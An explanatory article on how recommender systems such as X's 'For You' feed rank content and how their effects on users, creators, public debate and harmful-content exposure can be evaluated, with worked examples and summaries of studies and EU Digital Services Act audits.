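# Evaluating recommender systems by their effects on society, knowledge and markets

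## How recommender systems work and how they are usually judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger collection. It determines which posts appear first in a social feed, which video plays next, which songs fill a playlist and which products appear on a shop's front page. Nobody could browse the whole collection unaided. In early 2020, for example, users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* The system therefore has to predict what each user wants. Bauer, Said and Zangerle explain that it does this using information users provide directly and what it can infer from their past interactions.

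The companies that run these systems judge them mostly by engagement, meaning recorded user behavior such as clicks, likes, shares, plays and time spent. Engagement shows fairly well whether a feed holds people's attention, but it shows much less about how the feed affects public debate or the musicians and shopkeepers who depend on it for an audience. Regulators have started to ask about these effects. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*).

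### One feed request, start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023 and added its working settings in August 2026, so its "For You" feed is the easiest to examine in detail. Other large platforms use broadly the same steps.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform would take too much time and computing power. In the 2025 version of the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, this step collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow whose posts resemble things the user has liked. A post that isn't collected at this step cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

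Next a neural network makes predictions about each candidate. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August 2026 code, counts about sixty of them per post: how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost, copy the link, mute the author, report it, and so on. The system then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the platform gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes forecasts from value judgements. The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against what users later do, but the weights reflect the platform's judgement of what each action is worth, which data cannot show to be correct.

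*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists these weights in the August 2026 settings: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report. The following example applies only these four weights to three posts, with invented probabilities for each action. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, post B is a stranger's political provocation, and post C is a stranger's guide to fixing a bicycle.

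| Post | Like (× 0.5) | Reply (× 5) | Copied link (× 20) | Report (× −234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, photo | 20% → 0.100 | 1% → 0.050 | 0.1% → 0.020 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.168 |
| B, provocation | 6% → 0.030 | 4% → 0.200 | 0.2% → 0.040 | 0.03% → −0.070 | 0.200 |
| C, guide | 8% → 0.040 | 0.6% → 0.030 | 0.6% → 0.120 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.188 |

Ranked by this sum, the provocation (B) comes first and the photo (A) last, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo. X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers B to 0.150 and C to 0.141 and moves the photo to the top. If the reply weight is restored to 13.5, its value in the 2023 code, and everything else stays the same, B scores 0.405 after the discount, A 0.253 and C 0.179, so the provocation is first again.

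The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions. The large negative weight on reports therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which is a popular misreading. Antipov notes that the average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

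After scoring the posts, the system lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. The system also spreads out posts that resemble each other. It keeps 50 posts, runs a last check for spam and other unwanted material, and shows 35.

The system then logs what the user does, and those records become training data for the next version of the model. Platforms retrain often because a model that hasn't been trained on this week's posts soon gets worse at ranking them. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the behaviour trains the recommender, is called the feedback loop. It matters for evaluation because the log contains reactions only to what the system showed, so it isn't a neutral record of users' tastes.

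Recommender systems tend to favour popular items because they have more data on them, a tendency known as popularity bias. A model can learn a lot from a song with a million plays but almost nothing from one with ten, even if all ten listeners loved it, so it recommends the popular song and the obscure one stays at ten plays. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study whether this gap in plays keeps widening over many rounds of recommendations. X's code includes a modest countermeasure that can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed.

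Evaluators cannot yet determine a feed's effects from its code, so they have to examine its output. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's 2025 code relied on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. The August 2026 release filled in many of the weights, but platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 version. By 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* was reporting two more changes to the ranking. Even if the code were complete, the learned model at its centre would be too large for anyone to work out its behaviour by inspection.

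### The offline test

The cheaper of the two usual tests needs no live users. An evaluator takes a log of past behaviour, hides part of it, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks how high it ranks the items users chose in the hidden part. *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026), a study of transparency for item suppliers, uses a typical set-up, with 80% of the recorded interactions for training, 20% for evaluation, and public datasets on films (MovieLens-1M) and music (Last.fm).

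A common score for this test is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each item the user chose earns a credit of 1 / log₂(i + 1), where i is its position in the list. First place is worth 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, fourth 0.43 and fifth 0.39. The evaluator adds up the credits and divides by the total that a perfect ordering would earn, so the best possible score is 1.

Suppose a recommender ranks five songs, and the hidden part of the log shows that the listener played the ones ranked second and fifth. Those positions earn 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect list would rank the two songs first and second and earn 1.63, so the recommender's NDCG is 1.02 / 1.63, or 0.62. A list that sorts the same songs by total plays, regardless of the listener, might rank the two first and fourth. It would earn 1.43, for an NDCG of 0.88, and beat the personalised model.

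In published research, too, a new model can look good because it is compared with a badly built one. Bekavac and Mayer cite a replication study of neural recommenders from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. Of the 12 that the replicators could reproduce, 11 did worse than conceptually simple alternatives. Bekavac and Mayer also cite Hidasi and Czapp, who found that results change materially depending on which software package is used to run the comparison method.

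In the MovieLens dataset, 96% of possible user-film pairs have no recorded interaction, and in the Last.fm dataset, 99% of user-item pairs have none. NDCG in its usual form counts every pair without an interaction as a miss, so a song that a listener would have loved but never came across scores the same as one they would have hated. Since people mostly come across what is already popular or what an earlier recommender showed them, the test tends to reward models that recommend those same items.

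### The A/B test

An online A/B test avoids the problem of missing data by trying the new ranking on real people. The platform randomly assigns users to the current ranking or the new one and compares the two groups' average engagement. If the first group spends 50 minutes a day in the app and the second spends 50.5, the new ranking has a lift of 1%, provided the gap is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce. With enough users, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the ranking, so the difference in engagement can be attributed to the ranking.

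The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives a real example from TikTok (the name does not refer to the social network X). Engineers added a new way of finding candidates from one "vertical", or category of content. Over two launches, engagement with that category rose by 4.15%, while general engagement rose by 0.01%.

Both results were statistically significant, and a platform would call both a success. If the two figures count the same kind of engagement, then either the category is tiny, less than 0.3% of the total, or most of its gain was engagement that moved from other videos. The headline figure does not show which. Neither figure shows whether users were glad of the change, since what people click on can differ from what they value.

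### Compared with what?

For each of these results, an evaluator compared a ranking with an alternative, called the baseline. The TikTok engineers used the first launch as the baseline for the second, so they could add the two gains together. Studies of social effects also need a baseline. For example, amplification is how much more exposure a type of content gets under a ranking than under the baseline. Exposure means what users were shown, whether or not they acted on it.

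Suppose that political posts make up 12% of what users see in some feed. With invented but not outlandish figures, the four common baselines give these answers:

| Baseline | Political share under the baseline | Amplification | The baseline's own tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 15% | 0.8 | Towards accounts that post most often |
| Random draw from all posts | 6% | 2.0 | Towards whatever is most plentiful, spam included |
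| Most popular posts, the same for everyone | 16% | 0.75 | Towards what already has an audience |
| Last month's algorithm | 10% | 1.2 | Towards whatever last month's algorithm favoured |

So the same feed doubles the exposure of political posts or cuts it by a quarter, depending on the baseline. Outside researchers often choose the chronological feed as their baseline, which is easy to understand and which users may have experienced. Brookings points out that a purely chronological feed rewards people who flood it with posts to stay on top, so it isn't the natural state of things either.

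Companies usually compare a new algorithm with the previous one, because their engineers have to decide whether to ship an update. This comparison is a poor way to detect slow drift. If ten updates in a row each raise exposure to some harmful content by 2%, exposure rises by about 22% in total, but no single test shows more than a 2% increase.

The purpose of an evaluation usually determines which baseline to use. For example, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Someone who wants to know what that option changes should compare the personalised feed with it. Comparing the personalised feed with a random draw from all posts would tell them little, because nobody will scroll through such a feed.

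### Users, items and the whole system

An evaluator also has to decide whose outcomes to count. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) tried to organise a literature in which fields disagree about what to call an effect and what a given term means. They note at least twelve definitions of polarisation. The latest version of their survey covers 154 articles and sorts the findings into ten outcomes, including diversity, concentration, polarisation, radicalisation and volume (how much of something there is). It places these outcomes on the individual, item and ecosystem levels. An earlier version, still in circulation, covered 144 articles and had a fourth level for the AI model.

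Some outcomes exist on every level, and studies of these outcomes are the most likely to describe different findings in the same words. For volume in online retail, one study might measure whether shoppers spend more, another whether particular products sell more, and a third whether total consumption goes up. All three might report that "recommendations increase sales", though any one of these findings could be true without the others.

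An invented example shows how differently a recommender can affect listeners, artists and the system as a whole. Four listeners each play 100 songs a week, all by their favourite local artist, who is different for each listener. A new recommender introduces all four to the same international star. Each now plays 110 songs a week, 55 by the local artist and 55 by the star. The listeners seem better off, because they play more songs and hear two artists instead of one. But each local artist has lost 45% of their plays, and the largest share of all plays held by any one artist has risen from 25% to 50%.

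An A/B test of listeners' engagement would show a 10% lift, and the platform would launch the new recommender. The test could also show the artists' losses if someone counted plays by artist. Effects that may follow would be harder to detect. If a local artist gives up recording, both groups of listeners lose the songs at once, so the difference between the groups, which is all the test measures, stays the same.

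## What engagement metrics miss

An engagement test does not measure whether users were glad they clicked. It also leaves out people who never open the app but are affected by what others read there. And it covers only one company, whose gains may mean losses for musicians, shops or rival services, or a worse-informed public. Surveys can help identify clicks that users regret, but they reveal little about the effects on people who aren't surveyed.

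In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) argue that their own research field measures whatever is easy to measure. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too much on easily measured numbers during the Vietnam War. Of 117 papers on recommender systems from two major AI conference series in 2018 and 2019, over 92% relied entirely on offline tests. When the subject comes up, colleagues tend to tell Jannach and Bauer that they would need a real system, or that user studies are difficult.

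Easily measured metrics can mislead even companies that run real recommender systems. A company can raise its click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, by using clickbait headlines or moving the recommendations to a better spot on the page.

### Clicks that people regret

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host sees an empty bowl and refills it, although some guests were hoping it would go away. In their model, the platform's sole aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

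The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 plans ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time one item takes.
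- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper's word for this is "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but stays for as long as one item after another hooks system 1. This lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs W in lost time. So the expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net value to the user, S, are:

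T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all.

Take invented values of W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.8, and let the platform gradually switch to more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session (T) | Net value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
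| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0, because the user has quit | 0 (staying would give −1) |

The platform sees sessions get 60% longer, and then the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero net value.

An evaluator who sees only session length cannot distinguish this from a real improvement. Suppose the platform had instead found content that held system 2's interest for longer, raising q to 6/7 with p still at 0. Sessions would also have grown from 5 items to 7, but the user's net value would have risen from 3 to 4.2.

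Much of the content that is more moreish is probably also more enjoyable. If v rises with p, say as 1.6 + 0.8p, the user's net value climbs from 3 to a peak of 4 when sessions reach 6 items. A platform that maximises session length would extend sessions to about 11.5 items, where the net value is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to the peak, and the platform's logs don't show where the peak is.

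Return visits are a better sign of value to the user than session length, because in the model system 2 decides whether to open the app. But they show only that the net value is above zero, so users with net values of 1 and 3 both come back. The model also assumes that users can predict how a visit will turn out, which seems doubtful for people who open an app out of habit. Counting only system 2's preferences is also a choice, and someone could reasonably object that idle pleasure matters too.

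*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they ideally want. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed the content more. But they felt their time was less well spent than people whose recommendations followed their ideals, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So even asking people whether they enjoyed something doesn't show whether they value it on reflection.

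### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with stated preference, meaning what users say they want to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. As a chronological baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

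Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. Since everyone rated both feeds, differences between people could not explain differences between the feeds. For each tweet, participants said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. That last question matters because an algorithm that picks angrier tweets might simply be giving people what they want.

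The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely ratings vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
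| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But users rated the algorithm's picks barely better overall than the latest tweets. For political tweets they rated the picks slightly worse, the opposite of the engagement result.

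Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who choose what they see may exclude their opponents' tweets along with the abuse.

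A platform that ranked by stated preference might get a different result. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there were few civil tweets from opponents to include. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

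Rating tweets one at a time also misses preferences about the whole feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the balance of perspectives across their feeds instead of judging each post in isolation. Someone may want one opposing view in every ten posts and still answer "no" when asked about most of those posts individually.

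The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The ratings capture reactions immediately after reading, which may not last.

### X and its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform, by then renamed X, more broadly. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. They used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values that posts expressed, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

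To compare the algorithm's effects with each user's own values, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to the user and by how much the algorithm amplified them, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The average was −0.150. It was 0.302 for the posts published by accounts the user followed, before the algorithm chose among them. So people tend to follow accounts that share their values, and the algorithm then selects somewhat against those values. It amplified posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and security, and demoted posts expressing care and concern for others.

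The mismatch is weak and appears mostly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.229, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlations were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Participants also thought the algorithm suited their values better than it did, so an evaluator who relied on asking users would overestimate the fit.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The correlation was close to zero for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats' replies (−0.070), which would be consistent with people arguing with posts they dislike. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm could therefore treat an angry reply as a sign that the user wants similar posts and show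 more of them, leading to more angry replies.

Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates its data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some replies, but the opposite is true of likes and reposts. The researchers had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, the evidence on replies comes from only about 65 events. They also say that the mechanism still needs to be tested causally.

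X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly conceded the point. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response in which Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. X had since boosted the predictor 15-fold for friends' posts, a change Bier credited with cutting ragebait by an "order of magnitude". If so, the 2024 figures may no longer describe the feed. They still show how a weight can promote ragebait even when it has a reasonable basis, in this case that a reply usually takes more effort than a like.

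One alternative to ranking by engagement is to let people rank posts by their own values. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did this, the order of their new feeds did not correlate with the order of their engagement feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". Milli's team got results consistent with this worry when they re-ranked tweets by stated preference.

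### Effects on people who aren't there

Engagement metrics don't measure what happens after a click. A false rumour about a restaurant may entertain ten thousand users and drive the restaurant out of business, while a flood warning may reach only one user, who then knocks on every door in the street. An engagement metric would count ten thousand clicks for the rumour and one for the warning.

A feed can satisfy its users and still harm other people. If it makes users think worse of their political opponents, some of the harm falls on those opponents, whether or not they use the platform. The effects can also reach elections. *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) describes an experiment in which X's feed both raised engagement and shifted political opinion.

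Longer experiments don't fix this by themselves. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms' long-running comparisons of chronological and engagement-based feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make the posts or on the viewers' peers.

An ordinary A/B test may hide such effects, as with the local artist who gives up recording. If the new ranking makes some users angrier, they may take it out on friends who still have the old one, which shrinks the measured difference. This is called interference, where treating some people affects the people they are compared with. Interference can also happen through authors. Milli and colleagues point out that if authors learn that angry posts do well under the algorithm and write more of them, those posts fill the chronological feed too.

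Facebook has surveyed users on whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that posts with very high reach got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. The survey question prompts users to consider effects on other people, but their answers are guesses about harm and can't replace measuring it.

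### One company's gain

If a new ranking adds ten minutes to the average user's day, those minutes may come from a rival app, a newspaper or sleep. The platform logs the same ten minutes in each case, and it usually can't see what its users would have done elsewhere. TikTok's test of a new source of videos raised a similar question within one app, whether extra viewing in one category came from another, which the company can at least check.

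The problem also arises in retail. Jannach and Bauer point out that a perfectly accurate recommendation is of little use to a retailer if the customer would have bought the item anyway, and it may take the place of a recommendation that would have led to an additional sale.

Their example of a hotel booking site shows how interests can conflict. The traveller wants a reasonably priced room near the centre. The hotel chain wants to fill empty rooms, even in hotels that don't quite match the traveller's request. The site earns a percentage of the price, so it has an incentive to promote the hotels that pay the highest commission. More bookings would count as a success for the recommender, but they wouldn't show whether travellers paid more or whether better-suited hotels lost business.

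Engagement also has no fixed relationship to what happens to suppliers. In the invented example of the four local artists, plays rose as one star took half of the market, but in a real experiment at Netflix, engagement rose as concentration fell.

Engagement is just as poor a guide to public knowledge. An hour of video counts the same whether viewers learn something new, hear what they already knew or come away believing something false, and whether the uploader made the video or copied it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere. These pages were a success by the usual metric, but they added little to what anyone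 knew and took attention that might have gone to the original creators.

### The case for engagement

Platforms can collect engagement data from nearly every user, every day, at almost no cost, while most people never answer a survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as "sparse but of high quality" and uses the much denser behavioural data to make up for missing answers.

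Engagement also provides some evidence of what people want. In 2020, when Meta gave some users mostly chronological feeds, their time on Facebook fell by an average of 20% over three months, and on Instagram by 10%. Time spent is a form of engagement, so this evidence is partly circular. But Cunningham and colleagues report that users given such feeds also came back less, and that the effect lasted for months or years. People would presumably not keep returning to an engagement-based feed they found worthless.

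Platforms can also learn about the quality of content from who engages with it, without surveying users. Internal Facebook research from 2020 found that comments that drew reactions from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

Companies can also combine engagement with other signals. People with long experience in and around large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already do this, because a service that neglects the health of its platform won't last.

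### What platforms have disclosed

Much of the public evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They held a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms, and supplemented the discussion with published research and leaked documents. They concluded that ranking by engagement brings users back, and that adding signals other than engagement can bring back more of them.

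The best evidence that short-term engagement metrics can miss long-term effects comes from signals of item quality, such as clickbait scores. Facebook removed some of its quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was growing within three months.

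Companies usually decide whether to launch a change using tests that run for one or two weeks. A company that relied on these tests alone would have rejected both quality measures. These cases support measuring engagement over long periods rather than in the short tests that platforms run most often.

Controls such as "see less like this" give clearer signals, but on most platforms at most a few percent of people use them, except to follow accounts. People who don't use a control may still be unhappy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The company could have concluded from its logs that many people preferred whichever default it picked.

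A platform can choose whom to survey, so the answers don't come mainly from its most active users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items in their ranking. The practice may be rarer elsewhere, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls it "far from pervasive".

Because few people answer survey questions, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Differently worded questions, such as "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", can also get quite different answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

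Meta has since reported a more encouraging result in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching a user's interests actually did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking produced 5.4% more high survey ratings and 5.2% more engagement. The higher ratings were to be expected, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to this survey. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that ranking by users' answers can also serve the company's interests.

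In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested which survey questions help Meta predict whether someone will return the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference, and adding a question about interests raised accuracy to 78.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Asking how likely the person was to come back for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

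A company that keeps only the surveys that predict retention would keep the question about coming back and drop the one about whether the time was well spent, although the second is closer to what users value on reflection. Answers to the second question could still predict whether people stay for years, which Bakhshi and colleagues did not test. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

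In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The following year it stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also had special ranking rules for political or health content. So companies sometimes override engagement where the public has a stake. Effects on suppliers and competitors get less attention. None of the six kinds of metric that Cunningham and colleagues define measures what creators earn or what rival services lose.

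## Auditing exposure to harmful content

Companies sometimes override engagement voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to deal with systemic risks, its term for certain possible harms to the public or to groups of people. Besides the risks already mentioned, such as those to elections, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to children and to people's mental wellbeing.

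Article 34 of the Act requires each platform to assess these risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The platform must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how the design of its recommender system contributes to it. Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Under Article 37, the platform also pays an outside auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. The auditor's verdict is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

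Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 specifies how much exposure to harmful content is too much, or how to measure it. An engineer can't tell what to count from a phrase such as "serious negative consequences" to mental wellbeing.

### From a legal phrase to a scenario

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose a four-step audit for turning the legal phrase into a measurement: plan, define scenarios, measure and evaluate. An example scenario is a teenager who watches a few videos about weight loss.

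In the planning step, the auditors pick one product on one platform, because a single app can contain several recommenders. TikTok has one for the "For You" feed, another for the page of followed accounts and a third for search suggestions. The auditors also bring in people who know the product and the harm, which in this example would include platform engineers, researchers who study eating disorders and someone who can speak for teenagers. Meßmer and Degeling advise looking beyond the platform's users, since the app can also harm people who never open it.

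Next, the auditors describe the harm as a scenario with five parts:

| Part of the scenario | Weight-loss example |
|---|---|
| Affected party | An individual viewer |
| Relevant characteristics | Aged 15, has recently watched a few videos about weight loss |
| Harm | Sees a large number of videos that promote extreme thinness or eating very little |
| Platform's involvement | The recommender behind the main video feed |
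| Wider impact | More eating disorders among teenagers |

One legal risk can produce dozens of scenarios, so auditors have to choose among them. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. They reject the method used in many risk assessments, which multiplies a probability by a severity score, because they think putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is subjective and "borderline cynical".

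That leaves a lot to judgement. For example, they give normal priority to adverts that push unattainable bodies at users who feel insecure about their looks, because other media also spread the norms that cause the harm. The weight-loss scenario looks similar, but the viewer is a child and the repetition comes from the feed itself, so high priority seems right, though another auditor could reasonably disagree.

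In the third step, the auditors list possible measurements and compare how much of the scenario each would detect and how difficult it would be to carry out. In the last step, they interpret the results and write a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the audit after the platform makes changes.

A repeat audit can mislead if the platform's changes affect the measurement more than the harm. Suppose the auditors find weight-loss videos by their hashtags, and the platform responds by banning those hashtags. The next audit will find fewer videos, although the people who post them may have switched to other hashtags.

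### Prevalence, amplification and escalation

Three measures cover most of the scenario:

- Prevalence is the share of views that are of harmful content.
- Amplification is exposure under the ranking divided by exposure under the baseline.
- Escalation is the change in the harmful share along a viewing sequence.

In this invented example, a platform has 1 million users, who each watch 100 videos a day. Of these users, 10,000 are teenagers who have shown an interest in weight loss, and each sees 40 harmful videos a day. Everyone else sees one harmful video every ten days. The baseline is a feed without personalisation, in which 1% of videos are harmful.

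| Group | Views per day | Harmful views | Prevalence | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 teenagers interested in weight loss | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 40% | 40 |
| 990,000 other users | 99,000,000 | 99,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Whole platform | 100,000,000 | 499,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The teenagers make up 1% of users but get 80% of the harmful views. The platform could still truthfully report that only one view in 200 is harmful, and that its ranking halves exposure compared with an unpersonalised feed. If it removed every harmful video from everyone else's feed, overall prevalence would fall by a fifth, but the teenagers' exposure would not change.

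An auditor can avoid this by reporting both the average exposure and how exposure is spread across users. For example, the auditor could count the users for whom harmful content makes up more than a fifth of views. On this platform, that is 1% of users, or 10,000 people. The auditor can calculate this figure without guessing in advance which group is at risk.

Labelling errors distort the platform-wide average more than the figure for the teenagers. Nobody can watch 100 million views, so the auditor uses software to label the videos. Suppose the software catches 90% of harmful views and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured prevalence across the platform would be 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure, because there are so many harmless views to mislabel. For the teenagers it would be 37%, close to the true 40%.

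To measure escalation, the auditor sets up two test accounts, both with a declared age of 15. One account watches every weight-loss video to the end and the other skips them. Each goes through 200 videos, with these invented results:

| Position in the sequence | Harmful videos, account that watches | Harmful videos, account that skips |
|---|---|---|
| Videos 1–50 | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Videos 51–100 | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
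| Videos 101–150 | 12 (24%) | 2 (4%) |
| Videos 151–200 | 20 (40%) | 1 (2%) |

The share of harmful videos rises by 36 percentage points for the account that watches and doesn't rise for the account that skips. Over the whole sequence, 20% of the videos shown to the account that watches are harmful. An account shown ten harmful videos in every block of 50 would have the same average without any escalation.

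Because the accounts differ only in what they watch, the gap suggests that the feed responds to viewing history. One pair could differ by chance, so an auditor would run many pairs. The measure counts only how often harmful videos appear. A feed that moved from recommending videos about strict diets to videos about week-long fasts could become more dangerous while the harmful share stayed the same, so the auditor would also need to rate how extreme each video is.

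These measures describe what the teenager saw. Whether it changed how she thinks or eats is a separate question, which needs different evidence.

### Test accounts and simulated users

Scripted test accounts, called sock puppets, let an auditor control behaviour exactly and don't require the platform's cooperation. For a similar scenario about self-harm, Meßmer and Degeling sketch a test with accounts for users aged 18 to 25 that scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression. The largest example they describe is a study by Haroon and colleagues, who created 100,000 YouTube accounts and had each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The researchers concluded that YouTube's recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, towards increasingly radical content.

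Such a test can show how a feed responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. A script that plays every weight-loss video to the end may follow the topic more persistently than any real 15-year-old, who gets bored or puts the phone down. Platforms may also recognise scripted accounts and treat them differently, and most forbid them in their terms of service. A later test may give a different result because the algorithm or the supply of videos has changed.

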